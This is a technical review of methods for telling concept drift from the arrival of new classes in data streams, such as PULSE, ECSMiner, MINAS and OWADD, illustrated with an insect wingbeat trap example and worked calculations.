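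One explanation is that B has become rarer, so $\pi_B = \tfrac14$, and a new species C with $\pi_C = \tfrac14$ occupies the highest range. The other is that B still has a share of $\tfrac12$, but half of its insects now beat their wings faster, so $p_t(x|B) = \tfrac12 u_{600} + \tfrac12 u_{800}$. Multiplying out the mixture gives the same three terms in both cases. In the terms of *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), the faster wingbeats in B change the class-conditional distribution $p(X|y)$, whereas the arrival of C changes the class prior $p(y)$, although C has no labelled examples.

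Any mix of drift and a new class also fits the data. If some of the fast insects are B and the rest are C, the trap records the same signals whatever the proportion.

A method that uses only the unlabelled signals must therefore respond to the arrival and the move in the same way. Rejecting signals at 800 Hz wrongly rejects half of all B insects after a move, while labelling those signals B mislabels every C insect after an arrival. More data would not help, because a longer stream would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

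Drift in a known class and the arrival of a new class call for different repairs. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, point out that a model's maintainer should request updated labels after drift but investigate the new category after a novelty, and that confusing the two wastes money on labels and retraining. In the insect trap, a designer who mistakes drift in species B for a new species creates a separate label for fast B insects, while one who mistakes the new species C for drift in B trains the classifier to label C as B.

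Barcina-Blanco and colleagues recognise the same difficulty for the module that inspects their buffer of rejected samples, because a group of samples there may be a new class or a known class after a sharp change in the inputs.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

A limit on how fast classes can move would rule out some explanations. Suppose a species' frequency range can shift by at most 5 Hz from one chunk to the next. Then a group of signals that suddenly appears 100 Hz above B's range cannot be B. A group that slides from 600 to 800 Hz over 40 chunks, leaving no signals at 600 Hz, is probably B.

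Slow drift does not always produce intermediate samples, though. In a gradual drift, the old and new states coexist for a while, so B could go from 600 to 800 Hz without producing a single signal at 700 Hz. Halfway through, the trap would record exactly the mixture above. The speed limit helps only if individual samples fall between the old and new positions.

Well-separated clusters make it easier to notice a group and count its members, but they don't show which class the group belongs to. In the example, the three frequency ranges are 100 Hz apart, yet the arrival of a new class still looks like the movement of a known one.

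Labelling some of the insects is a direct way to tell drift from a new class. If all the signals between 750 and 850 Hz come from one species, one correct label is enough. If B and C share the range, more labels are needed. Even if C made up 26% of the group, ten insects chosen at random would all be B about 5% of the time. The trap would also have to keep some of the insects it rejects so that they could be labelled.

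### Open set label shift

Another way out is to assume that the classes themselves do not change, only how common they are. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, worked out what this assumption makes possible. Their setting has a labelled source dataset with $k$ classes and an unlabelled target dataset, which may contain one class more. The class shares can change freely, but for every known class $j$,

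$$p_s(x|y=j) = p_t(x|y=j),$$

where $s$ stands for source and $t$ for target. Their motivating example is medical diagnosis. The prevalence of known diseases changes while their symptoms stay the same, and then a disease such as COVID-19 arrives.

The assumption rules out the move because it fixes B's frequencies, but it does not yet determine the class shares. The new class could also include some of the signals at 400 and 600 Hz, so its share could be 25% or more.

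Garg and colleagues therefore ask when the target data have only one solution. They prove that a condition they call weak positivity is necessary if every class occurs in the target. There must be a region of the input space where the new class never occurs and where the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution there is a weighted sum of the others'. This is not sufficient, because two different regions can meet the condition and lead to different answers. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

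- Strong positivity: within a region free of the new class, each known class has some inputs that no other known class produces.
- Separability: the new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and the known distributions are linearly independent.

An example with overlap shows how strong positivity works. Suppose C is spread evenly from 600 to 700 Hz, so it shares the upper half of B's range, and the target stream contains 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. Only B produces signals between 550 and 600 Hz, and half of all B insects fall in that range. Those signals make up 15% of the stream, so B's share must be 30%. A's range contains all A insects and 50% of the signals, so A's share is 50%. The remaining 20% is the new class, C.

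Once the shares are known, the distribution of the new class follows by subtraction:

$$p_t(x|U) = \frac{1}{\pi_U}\left(p_t(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, p_s(x|y=j)\right).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class for any input. For example, an insect at 625 Hz has a 40% chance of being C. The best classifier labels it B and is wrong 40% of the time, so solving the identification problem does not remove errors where classes overlap.

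If C instead spans 550 to 750 Hz and the class shares stay the same, no frequency belongs to B alone any more, so the condition fails. A method that still treated 550 to 600 Hz as exclusive to B would count 20% of all signals there. It would then estimate B's share of the stream at 40% and C's at 10%, which is half of C's true share.

One could estimate the shares from finite data by treating each known class separately. This is positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, in which one dataset contains only the class of interest and the other is an unlabelled mixture of that class with everything else. The new class's share is whatever remains. Garg and colleagues found that the errors accumulate when there are many classes. For example, if each of ten estimates is two percentage points too high, the estimate for the new class is 20 points too low.

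Their own method, PULSE, first uses an ordinary classifier to estimate the relative proportions of the known classes in the target. It then resamples the source data to match, which leaves a single PU problem of separating the known classes as a whole from the new one. A second classifier, trained on that problem, estimates the share of the new class and the probability that a sample belongs to it. On seven datasets of images, text, and biological and medical data, PULSE improved target accuracy by 10 to 25% over methods for adapting to new domains with unknown classes.

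These benchmarks were semi-synthetic and built to satisfy the assumption, but mosquitoes' wing beats change with temperature. A method of this kind, applied to the move, would estimate that B has fallen to 25% and infer that a new class has arrived at 800 Hz, and the unlabelled frequencies would provide no evidence against this. PULSE also compares two complete datasets, so a stream would need enough recent samples to form the second one. These would have to be collected over a period too short for the classes to drift, perhaps a day but not a season.

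### What drift detectors respond to

Many stream systems run a separate drift detector that raises an alarm when it detects a change. Supervised detectors monitor the classifier's errors. Shang and colleagues describe an early example, the drift detection method (DDM) of Gama and colleagues. In DDM, the system starts training a new classifier when the recent error rate reaches a warning level, and replaces the old classifier with the new one when the rate reaches a drift level.

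Monitoring a single error rate takes little computation and avoids needless retraining when the inputs change but accuracy stays the same. However, counting errors requires true labels, and samples of an unknown class have none. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of known samples, and a new class grows to make up 20% of the stream. The classifier gets all of the new samples wrong, so its real error rate rises to 24%, but the detector can only count errors on labelled samples, where the rate is still 5%.

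Komorniczak illustrates this difficulty in *Synthetic Non-stationary Data Streams for Recognition of the Unknown* with a stream that contains both drift in known classes and new classes. Adaptive Windowing, a supervised detector, could react only to the drift, while an unsupervised detector could react to both. A supervised detector may still raise an alarm later, once labels for the new class arrive and the classifier's errors on it are counted.

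Error monitoring can also miss drift in known classes. In *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, Lu, Lu and colleagues note that it often fails in the early stages, when the distribution is changing but the error rate is not. They propose an index based on the classifier's uncertainty instead. Like any confidence measure, though, uncertainty can miss an unknown class. The softmax classifier with classes at 1 and −1, for example, was almost certain about the unknown class at 10.

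Unsupervised detectors compare recent inputs with earlier ones and need no labels. They can react to a new class when it first appears, but they also react to other changes in the inputs. For example, a detector might track the average of all inputs. If the known samples average 0 and a new class averaging 10 makes up 10% of the stream, the overall average moves to 1. It also moves to 1 if every known sample shifts by 1. Shang and colleagues point out that $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, also changes when class A becomes more common and class B rarer, even though both classes look the same as before and the classifier's boundary may still be right.

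More elaborate detectors measure more than an average, but they usually still raise only an alarm, without identifying the event that caused it.

### Komorniczak's stream generator

Testing a detector on both drift in known classes and the arrival of new ones requires knowing when each occurred. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) makes this point and observes that researchers therefore keep using synthetic streams, although the synthetic concepts may not represent real data well. The accuracy of the classifier that uses the detector is a poor substitute for known event times because, as Komorniczak notes, it favours detectors that raise too many alarms.

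Her generator, the Open World Data Stream Generator with Concept Non-stationarity (OWDSG), produces streams in which the times of drifts and new classes are known. It draws clusters with Madelon, the hypercube-based procedure behind the hyperCube datasets, and arranges the samples into chunks. For each chunk, it samples the known classes in chosen proportions, replaces some of those samples with samples from the classes that have emerged so far, and shuffles the result. At a drift, the known classes switch to different clusters, while the new classes keep their original clusters for the rest of the stream. Drifts and new classes both appear abruptly between one chunk and the next. The user sets the number of drifts and new classes, the share of each chunk that goes to the newest class, the dimensionality, and whether all new classes get the same label.

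This construction makes drift distinguishable from novelty in the inputs, because drift empties the old clusters of the known classes, while the arrival of a new class only leaves them with fewer samples. A method could learn to tell the two apart on OWDSG streams by checking whether old clusters disappear, and then fail on a stream in which half a class moves, as B did in the trap.

**Detecting drift and new classes.** The first experiment asked whether an unsupervised drift detector with the right sensitivity could find drifts alone, or drifts and new classes together. Komorniczak tested four:

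- the Margin Density Drift Detector (MD3), which measures how many samples lie near the classifier's decision boundary;
- the Centroid Distance Drift Detector (CDDD), which follows the centres of the data;
- the One Class Drift Detector (OCDD), which fits a model to the earlier data and counts outliers;
- the Parallel Activations Drift Detector (PADD), which passes samples through a neural network and applies repeated t-tests to the outputs.

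Each stream had 300 chunks of 500 samples. Komorniczak used only five features so that drift would be easy to detect. Each stream started with two known classes and contained two drifts and three new classes, evenly spaced. The newest class made up 10%, 20% or 50% of each chunk. She ran every detector at ten sensitivity settings on ten streams for each of these percentages.

With new classes at 10%, only CDDD flagged the first new class, even at high sensitivity, and it missed the second and third. At 50%, all four detectors reacted to both drifts and new classes. In between, some settings raised alarms for drifts but not for new classes. A system could in principle run one detector at two settings and flag a possible new class when only the more sensitive setting raises an alarm. Komorniczak warns that the two settings would need precise calibration for each type of stream and each detector.

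The scheme would also tell drifts from new classes only by how many samples they affect. Before any new class has appeared, a drift in these streams affects every sample, whereas a new class at the 10% setting affects only a tenth of them. The pair of detectors would mistake a drift in one rare class for a new class, and a new class that made up half the stream for a drift. The order of sizes can even reverse within a single stream. At the 50% setting, the original classes make up roughly a quarter of each chunk after two new classes have arrived, so the second drift affects fewer samples than the next new class does.

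Komorniczak presented the alarms as plots over time, without error rates, so the experiment shows tendencies but doesn't rank the detectors. Her 2026 study gives numbers for 1,800 streams with 50 features, in which new classes made up 5 to 30% of a chunk. New classes were again harder to detect than drifts. For streams with seven new classes and the widest separation between clusters, CDDD's alarms were on average 1.5 chunks from the nearest real event, but the real events were on average 14.5 chunks from the nearest alarm. Komorniczak attributes this to CDDD's inability to detect new classes, although in the earlier, five-feature streams CDDD was the only detector to catch the arrival of a new class at the 10% setting.

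The second experiment used OWDSG for open set recognition. Its streams again had 300 chunks of 500 samples, but now with 70 features. Four new classes appeared at even intervals, with the newest making up 20% of each chunk, and the two original classes drifted once, at chunk 150. Each class had one, three or five clusters, as more clusters were expected to make the task harder.

The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained for ten passes (epochs) over each chunk. It had an output for every class from the start, but an output counted only after labels for its class had arrived, and the newest class never had labels. The network rejected a sample if the highest output, which is the support for the best label, fell below the threshold $\mu - \epsilon\sigma$ introduced earlier, with $\epsilon$ from −0.5 to 3. If the support averages 0.9 with a standard deviation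 of 0.1, the threshold ranges from 0.95 down to 0.6.

When the first unknown class appeared, the outer and overall scores fell markedly. The drift at chunk 150 lowered all four scores, including the inner score, which ignores rejection. This makes sense because the drift puts known samples into clusters the network has never trained on, so both rejection and labeling get worse.

The network did not have to tell drift from novelty, however, because true labels for the known classes arrived one step after each prediction, whether or not those classes had drifted. It could therefore start relearning them immediately. Any sample still unlabeled after that step had to belong to the unknown class. Komorniczak's network did not use this information, but a method that did would perform better in the experiment than in practice. She acknowledges that labels in real applications nearly always come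 late, and intended the experiment to demonstrate the generator rather than compare methods.

In *OEBench*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 55 real data streams from areas such as environmental monitoring, sales prediction and fraud detection. None came with a record of which samples were outliers or when drift occurred, so the researchers estimated both with groups of detectors. In 80% of the datasets, the detectors found drift between neighbouring windows of data more than 10% of the time, and in 90% of the datasets they flagged over 2% of the samples as outliers. Removing the flagged samples did not always improve accuracy. Diao and colleagues explain that nobody knows whether these samples were outliers, and some may have been samples from known classes that had drifted.

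### Removing the tail before comparing

Shang and colleagues designed a detector that identifies whether a change is a new class or drift. They reason that a new class adds unusual samples to an otherwise unchanged group, while drift changes the whole group. The detector therefore removes the most unusual samples and compares the rest with the training data. It classifies the change as a new class if the remaining samples look like the training data, and as drift if they still look different.

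The method works on a trained neural network and needs no labels from the stream. It sorts incoming samples by the class the network predicts and examines each group separately, which prevents a mere change in class shares from raising an alarm. To measure how unusual a sample is, it uses the activations $Z(x)$, the outputs of the neurons in one hidden layer. For each class it constructs a fixed reference point $B$, the radial base. The coordinates of $B$ are the average activations of the class in training, except that the method multiplies the larger averages (by default, those above the median) by a factor such as 2. The radial distance of a sample is

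$$d(x) = \|Z(x) - B\|.$$

The multiplication places $B$ well beyond the class in the directions of the neurons that respond most strongly to that class. The derivative of the distance $d$ with respect to one activation $Z_i$ is $(Z_i - B_i)/d$, so the distance is most sensitive to the neurons where $Z_i$ is farthest from $B_i$. A sample from another class should activate those neurons less and so lie farther from $B$.

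The method then uses two Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to distinguish drift from novelty. Each test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples and checks whether chance could explain it. For the first test, the method discards the largest distances in the new data, for example the top 20%, cuts the training distances at the corresponding point, and compares what remains. If the difference is significant, it reports drift. Otherwise, it compares the complete sets and reports novelty if they differ significantly. If neither test finds a significant difference, it reports no change.

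Suppose the network assigns 100 recent samples to class A, but only 80 belong to it and the other 20 come from a new class and have larger distances. Discarding the 20 samples with the largest distances leaves the 80 from class A, which match the training data, and the second test then detects the 20 from the new class. If there is no new class but all 100 samples have drifted, the 80 that remain still differ from the training data.

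The result depends on how many samples the method discards. If 40 of the 100 samples belong to the new class, discarding the top 20 leaves at least 20 new-class samples among the remaining 80, and the method is likely to report drift. Shang and colleagues found that novelty detection worked best when the fraction discarded roughly matched the proportion of new samples, and they recommend setting it from an estimate of that proportion. A user seldom has such an estimate before the new class arrives. The estimate must also be for the samples that share a predicted label, where the proportion can be much higher than in the whole stream. For example, if ten known classes are equally common and a new class makes up 10% of the stream and always gets the same label, it accounts for 53% of the samples with that label.

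The method does not solve the identification problem either. In the trap, the closed-set classifier labels everything above 500 Hz as B, so half of the B group consists of the signals around 800 Hz. Suppose these have the larger radial distances. If the method cuts the farthest 20%, the remaining signals still differ from the training data and it reports drift. If it cuts 50%, they match and it reports novelty. With either cut, it gives the same verdict whether a new class arrived or the old one moved, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. The method assumes that drift affects most of a class, while novelty only adds a tail at large radial distances. A new class that activated the chosen neurons even more strongly than the old one could lie closer to $B$, where the cut would not remove it.

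Shang and colleagues first tested their detector on synthetic Gaussian data with 15 features, against four methods that detect distribution changes without identifying their type. They simulated drift by adding a small offset to the test data, and novelty by adding a larger offset to 20% of the samples. Their detector caught drift more often than the other methods at every offset, and novelty more often at most offsets. But when they varied the number of features, a kernel-based test called maximum mean discrepancy was better at detecting novelty. Their detector was about 100 times faster than the other methods because it compares single numbers instead of long vectors.

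The test creates its synthetic novelty by moving a fifth of the known data. A partial drift, like B's move in the trap, also moves part of the known data. The test therefore shows that the method responds to a shift in part of the data, but not that it recognises new classes.

Another experiment used real categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The researchers simulated drift by blurring the test images, and novelty by adding 20 to 40 images from a category absent from training. The method detected both events at relatively high rates on the two network layers they tried. However, these rates do not distinguish events the method missed from events it mistook for the other kind, which is the error it was designed to prevent.

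Shang and colleagues also simulated drift and new classes separately, so no test batch contained both. If all of class A drifts while samples from a new class are labelled A, the first test finds a difference and the method returns "drift" and "no novelty" without running the second test. A maintainer who then retrains on fresh labels for the known classes would correct the model for class A but miss the new class.

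## How do methods built for streams detect a new class and learn it?

Shang and colleagues' detector can detect that a new class has arrived, but it does not identify which samples belong to it or train a classifier to recognise them. Methods for concept evolution try to do both. They set aside samples that fit no known class and, once similar ones have accumulated, treat the group as a new class.

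### The buffer-and-cluster procedure

Suppose the insect trap's classifier was trained on two mosquito species, and bees start to arrive. A typical method works in six steps. Each step involves a tradeoff between missed classes, where samples of a new class get a known label, and false classes, where samples of a known class get a new label.

1. The method gives a known label to any sample that lies in or near the region of a known class. Wide regions let in bees, and narrow ones keep out mosquitoes.
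2. It stores all other samples in a buffer. Long storage gives a rare class time to accumulate, but noise and outdated samples accumulate too and can pass for a class.
3. From time to time, it searches the buffer for a group whose members are close to each other and far from the known classes. Insisting on a large, tight group prevents false discoveries but misses small or scattered classes.
4. It decides whether the group is a new class or a known class that has drifted, usually by its distance from the known classes. A high distance threshold misses new classes, while a low one turns drift into false classes.
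5. It learns the group, either at once under a provisional label or later, when the true labels arrive. Learning at once helps with the next bee, but a false class then also becomes part of the model.
6. It discards old samples and old regions. If it forgets too early, a returning class looks new. If it forgets too late, outdated regions can accept samples of a new class.

OLINDDA, by Spinosa, Carvalho and Gama, was one of the first methods of this kind. It treats all known data as a single "normal" class made of k-means clusters. According to *MINAS* (de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, 2015), OLINDDA keeps three sets of clusters: the original normal clusters, which never change; later extensions of the normal class; and novelties.

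Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) criticise two of OLINDDA's assumptions in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*. OLINDDA draws a spherical boundary around the normal class, and it accepts a group as new only if the group is at least as dense as that class. If bee signals varied more than mosquito signals, OLINDDA would never recognise the bees as a class, however many arrived.

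### ECSMiner

In *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams* (2009), Masud and colleagues looked for unlabelled samples that were close to one another and far from the training samples. Their later method, ECSMiner, adds time limits to this approach and handles several known classes.

ECSMiner trains one classifier, such as a decision tree, on each labelled chunk of 2,000 samples, and keeps an ensemble of six. After training a seventh, it compares all seven on the latest labelled chunk and drops the least accurate.

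ECSMiner also summarises each classifier's training data. It divides the chunk into about 50 clusters and stores the size, centre and radius (the distance from the centre to the farthest member) of each. Each cluster defines a sphere, and together the spheres mark the region covered by the classifier's training data. A new sample counts as an outlier only if it lies outside the spheres of all six classifiers. Otherwise, the ensemble labels it immediately by majority vote.

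ECSMiner's known region has an outer edge, like the Extreme Value Machine's, but one stray training sample can move it much farther out. If 49 members of a cluster lie within 1 unit of the centre and the last lies 5 units away, the radius is 5. Using more, smaller clusters reduces this problem, and Masud and colleagues found that ECSMiner missed fewer new-class samples as they increased the number of clusters.

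*AnyNovel*, which presents a rival method for recognising human activities, argues that ECSMiner and MINAS find new classes only outside a global boundary and so miss those that appear between known ones. In ECSMiner, however, examples of a new class that fell between two spheres would still be flagged as outliers, unless the spheres were wide enough to close the gap.

ECSMiner can wait for up to $T_c$ further samples before it labels an outlier. The true label arrives after $T_l$ samples. $T_c$ must be smaller than $T_l$, because otherwise the true label would be available by the time ECSMiner had to decide, and no classifier would be needed. In the main experiments, $T_c$ was 400 and $T_l$ was 1,000.

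ECSMiner stores outliers in a buffer. It removes each one after 2,000 more samples arrive, or earlier if its label arrives and is a known class, or if an updated ensemble no longer treats it as an outlier.

**The q-NSC score.** To decide whether the outliers belong together, ECSMiner compares two averages for each outlier $x$. $\bar D_{\text{out}}(x)$ is its mean distance to the $q$ nearest other outliers. $\bar D_{\text{known}}(x)$ is its mean distance to the $q$ nearest samples of a known class, for whichever known class makes this smallest. The $q$-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient is

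$$q\text{-NSC}(x) = \frac{\bar D_{\text{known}}(x) - \bar D_{\text{out}}(x)}{\max\big(\bar D_{\text{known}}(x),\ \bar D_{\text{out}}(x)\big)}.$$

If an outlier's mean distance is 6 to the nearest known group and 2 to the other outliers, its score is $(6-2)/6 = 0.67$. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.67. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that the outlier is closer to other outliers than to any known class.

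A classifier votes for a new class if more than $q$ outliers have positive scores, and ECSMiner reports the class only if all six classifiers vote for it. To save time, ECSMiner calculates the scores for clusters of outliers instead of individual outliers.

The score does not depend on the scale of the distances, so distances of 0.6 and 0.2 also give 0.67. It also does not distinguish a new class from a known class that has shifted suddenly, as half of species B did in the wing-beat trap.

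**How many samples it takes.** Masud and colleagues set $q$ to 50 and recommend values between 20 and 100. Higher values reduced false classes but could make the method miss any class with too few samples in a chunk. Larger ensembles also reduced false classes, but those with more than six classifiers missed more samples from new classes because more classifiers had to agree.

With $q$ at 50, ECSMiner needs at least 51 outliers within about 2,000 arrivals, so a class that makes up less than about 2.5% of the stream will usually go undetected. The deadline $T_c$ causes errors even for more common classes. If a new class makes up 10% of the stream and all its samples are outliers, the 51st arrives after about 510 samples. By then, the first 11 have passed the 400-sample deadline and been labeled as a known class. At 5% of the stream, the 51st arrives after about 1,020 samples, and 31 of the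 51 have passed the deadline. Masud and colleagues found that a longer $T_c$ reduced the share of new samples missed.

If two new classes, such as bees and wasps, arrive together, ECSMiner labels them all "novel" and learns the difference only from the true labels. It trains on a chunk once all 2,000 labels have arrived, between 1,000 and 3,000 samples after a new class first appears, depending on where in the chunk the class starts. Until then, it has to keep detecting the class as a group of outliers.

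Only the newest classifier has been trained on the bees, so the other five could outvote it. ECSMiner therefore ignores an older classifier's vote if the sample is an outlier for that classifier and a newer one assigns it to a class the older one never learned.

### ECSMiner against OLINDDA

Masud and colleagues combined OLINDDA with an ensemble classifier to make two baselines, one with a separate OLINDDA model for each known class and one with a single model for all of them. The table shows the results with decision trees. Each cell lists $M_{\text{new}}$ (new-class samples missed) and then $F_{\text{new}}$ (known-class samples mistaken for new).

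| Dataset | ECSMiner | OLINDDA, one model per class | OLINDDA, single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with drift and new classes | 0.0% / 0.02% | 26.5% / 1.6% | 96.2% / 0.1% |
| KDD Cup 99 (network connections) | 1.0% / 0.9% | 13.2% / 4.3% | 96.9% / 0.03% |
| Forest Cover (land survey records) | 0.2% / 3.0% | 30.7% / 1.1% | 70.1% / 0.2% |

The single model does worst at finding new classes because it absorbs each one it finds into "normal", leaving less space for the next. On Forest Cover, ECSMiner found nearly all new samples but also raised the most false alarms. Its results also depended on the base classifier. With a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of trees, it missed 8.4% of new samples on Forest Cover and 5.9% on KDD.

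Masud and colleagues arranged the Forest Cover stream so that each chunk held only two or three classes, which suited the method. A new class therefore probably made up much of any chunk it appeared in and quickly supplied the 51 outliers.

In another experiment, which checked whether drift alone triggers false discoveries, ECSMiner made none on a stream with drift but no new classes. However, this was real drift, which moved the boundary between two classes but left the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a method that measures distances between inputs had no change to detect.

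The synthetic stream in the table is more informative on this point because its class means did move. They moved at a steady rate, though, and ECSMiner received each sample's true label 1,000 samples later, so it could follow them. Neither stream shows how ECSMiner would respond if a known class jumped to a new position.

### MINAS

MINAS needs labels only for its initial training. It represents each known class by a set of micro-clusters, usually 100, and stores four things about each: the number of samples $N$, their sum $LS$, the sum of their squares $SS$, and the time at which the cluster last received a sample. With a single feature, the centre and spread are

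$$c = \frac{LS}{N}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{SS}{N} - \left(\frac{LS}{N}\right)^2}.$$

For samples at 1, 2 and 3, $N$ is 3, $LS$ is 6 and $SS$ is 14, so the centre is 2 and the spread is 0.82. If a fourth sample arrives at 4, the totals become 4, 10 and 30, which gives a centre of 2.5 and a spread of 1.12. MINAS can make this update without storing the earlier samples.

The radius of a micro-cluster is its spread times a constant factor. A new sample within the radius of the nearest micro-cluster gets that cluster's label, and any other sample goes into the buffer as "unknown". If a cluster's samples are normally distributed in one dimension, a factor of 1.1 would leave 27% of them outside the radius, and a factor of 2 would leave 5%. Some of the samples left outside may still fall within a neighbouring micro-cluster of the same class.

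Once the buffer holds enough samples, MINAS clusters them and checks each cluster. The cluster must have a minimum number of members, and its centre must be farther from the nearest known centre than the cluster's own spread. The second condition is mild, since a cluster with a spread of 2 meets it if the nearest known centre is 2.1 away.

MINAS then compares the distance from the group's centre to the nearest known micro-cluster with a threshold $T$. If the distance is at most $T$, MINAS treats the group as an extension of that micro-cluster's class and gives it the same label, which lets the method learn a drifted class without true labels. If the distance is greater, the group becomes a "novelty pattern" with a provisional name such as NP1. In either case, the group's micro-clusters join the model and help to label later samples.

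De Faria and colleagues tried three rules for $T$. The strictest sets $T$ to 1.1 times the spread of the nearest micro-cluster. The other two use the mean or the maximum distance between that micro-cluster and the other micro-clusters of its class.

Suppose the nearest known micro-cluster is centred at 0 with a spread of 1, the other micro-clusters of its class are up to 4 units away, and the buffer contains a group centred at 3. Under the strictest rule, $T = 1.1$, so the group counts as a new class. Under the maximum rule, $T = 4$, so it counts as an extension of the known class. The maximum rule is right if the group consists of mosquitoes on a warm day, but the strictest rule is right if it consists of bees. Because the distance is 3 in both cases, no value of $T$ is right for both.

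The strictest rule worked best overall. On the KDD data, the two looser rules gave the worst results of all the settings tested, because MINAS treated new classes as extensions of known ones. Even the strictest rule had this problem on SynEDC, a synthetic stream with 20 classes, some of which overlap. After the first 100,000 samples, MINAS still detected unfamiliar samples but assigned them to old classes, and its error rose.

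A variant updated the centre and radius of a micro-cluster whenever the cluster accepted a sample, much as sOSR does. On a simple four-class stream, this let the model follow gradual drift. On SynEDC, where classes lie close together, wrongly accepted samples shifted the clusters and caused more errors.

By default, MINAS searches its buffer of rejected samples once 2,000 have accumulated. Every 4,000 arrivals, it also deletes buffered samples that are more than 4,000 arrivals old, so none stays for more than about 8,000. The search therefore never starts unless MINAS rejects at least a quarter of the samples over such a period. A new class that makes up 5% of the stream would supply only about 400 samples in that time, so MINAS could overlook it unless it was also rejecting many other samples.

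De Faria and colleagues also tried searching after only 50 buffered samples. This worked better on SynEDC than the other alternative settings they tried, but across the datasets, frequent searches mostly produced more novelty patterns without reducing the error.

### What the labels contribute

To compare ECSMiner and MINAS on equal terms, de Faria and colleagues built a version of ECSMiner that works without labels. It groups the unknown samples and uses those groups to label later samples. They also ran the original with a label delay of 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

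On SynEDC, ECSMiner did much better when it received labels after 1,000 samples than when it received none. With the longer delay, it reported many more novelty patterns on SynEDC, and its error on the simple four-class stream rose towards the end. ECSMiner does not add the groups it detects to its model, so it must detect the same class repeatedly until a classifier has learned the labels. On Forest Cover, however, labels did not improve ECSMiner, and the version with the lowest error used decision trees and no labels.

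Without labels, MINAS had error rates similar to ECSMiner's on most datasets and produced fewer novelty patterns. ECSMiner did better on SynEDC, but it gave each batch of unknown samples a new label, and the combined error (CER) tends to be lower when there are many small groups because it matches groups to classes.

In MINAS-AL, another version, an expert labels the centre of each new micro-cluster. The experimenters simulated the expert by using the most common true class in the cluster. With these few labels, MINAS-AL performed comparably to ECSMiner with all labels on most datasets. On KDD, it did worse than plain MINAS, which de Faria and colleagues attribute to the scoring. The evaluator can match an unlabelled pattern to a different class each time it repeats the matching, but a pattern labelled by the expert keeps its label even if most of its later samples come from another class.

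### When a forgotten class returns

*Toward Utilitarian Online Learning with Class Evolution* (Cao, 2025) treats the emergence, disappearance and reoccurrence of classes as parts of the same problem.

ECSMiner treats a class as known only while at least one classifier in the current ensemble has trained on it. If only the oldest classifier has trained on a class, ECSMiner treats the class as outdated and removes that classifier. With chunks of 2,000 samples, and if ECSMiner removes classifiers in order of age, a class stops being known about 10,000 samples after it last appeared.

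The mosquito that disappears for the winter would therefore return as a new class. Rejecting it is safer than calling it a bee, but the trap's owner has to label it again. ECSMiner's definition of a known class also affects its scores, because detecting a forgotten class again counts as a success. Classes in the KDD data come and go often, so some of ECSMiner's detections there may have been of classes it had learned earlier.

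MINAS moves a micro-cluster to a "sleep memory" if it has received no samples in the last time window. When a new group forms in the buffer and lies too far from every active micro-cluster, MINAS compares it with the sleeping ones. If one of them is within $T$ of the group, the group takes that micro-cluster's label and the micro-cluster becomes active again.

The comparison happens only after enough samples have accumulated, so the first mosquitoes of spring still count as unknown. It also works only if the class returns to nearly the same position. If the mosquitoes come back in warmer weather with faster wing beats, they may lie more than $T$ from their old position and become a novelty pattern. Conversely, a different insect that appears at the mosquitoes' old position gets their label. Sleeping micro-clusters stay in memory indefinitely unless the user sets a limit, and each search takes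 longer as they accumulate.

Other methods try to reduce the harm caused by forgetting. *AnyNovel* lists *Detecting recurring and novel classes in concept-drifting data streams*, a later paper by Masud and several of the same colleagues, among the methods that add discovered classes to the model to recognise them later. Cao's first method includes a fallback for when the system wrongly treats a class as having disappeared. Cao's methods learn from one sample at a time and store no past data, so they don't need a buffer, but they need true labels for at least some samples of a new class.

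### OWADD

ECSMiner and MINAS keep the full features of rejected samples in memory. OWADD, the Open World Autoencoding Drift Detector, reduces each sample to a single number. Komorniczak built it around an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through layers too narrow to hold all of it. In her experiments, the samples have 50 features and the network has three layers of ten neurons. The reconstruction error of a sample is the total difference between its features and the network's output:

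$$e(x) = \sum_i |x_i - A(x)_i|.$$

The network learns to reproduce the patterns of its training data, so samples with other patterns usually have larger errors.

OWADD trains the autoencoder on the first chunk, without labels, and then copies the autoencoder. The original detects drift and retrains on the current chunk after each alarm. The copy recognises unknown samples and stays fixed until someone confirms a new class and requests an update, because retraining it earlier could teach it to treat an unconfirmed class as known.

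The adapting autoencoder first fills a buffer with 1,000 reconstruction errors for reference. For each later chunk, OWADD draws 30 errors at random from the buffer and 30 from the chunk, then uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the chunk's errors are larger on average. It runs this test on 15 such random draws and raises an alarm if more than 30% of the tests (at least five) are significant at the 5% level.

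Repeating the test makes a false alarm less likely. A single test would give a false alarm for 5% of unchanged chunks. If the 15 tests were independent, five or more would be significant by chance for about 0.06% of unchanged chunks. The true rate is higher because all the tests use the same chunk and buffer.

Small samples limit what the tests can detect. If a new class makes up 5% of a chunk, a draw of 30 contains only one or two of its samples. After an alarm, OWADD empties the buffer, which takes five chunks of 200 samples to refill. Until the buffer is full, OWADD cannot raise another alarm, and if a new class arrives, the errors on its samples become part of the reference.

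**The density threshold.** OWADD recognises unknown samples by estimating how common each size of reconstruction error is among known samples. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each observed error and adds the bumps up to a smooth curve. It rejects a new sample as unknown if the curve's height at that sample's error is below a threshold $\delta$, set to 0.02.

Suppose the errors of known samples follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. With a density threshold $\delta$ of 0.02, OWADD accepts errors between about 21.7 and 38.3 and rejects about 10% of known samples, including some with unusually small errors. If the standard deviation were 10, the same threshold would reject 24%. A suitable $\delta$ therefore depends on the scale of the errors, and a user would have to choose it again for each kind of data.

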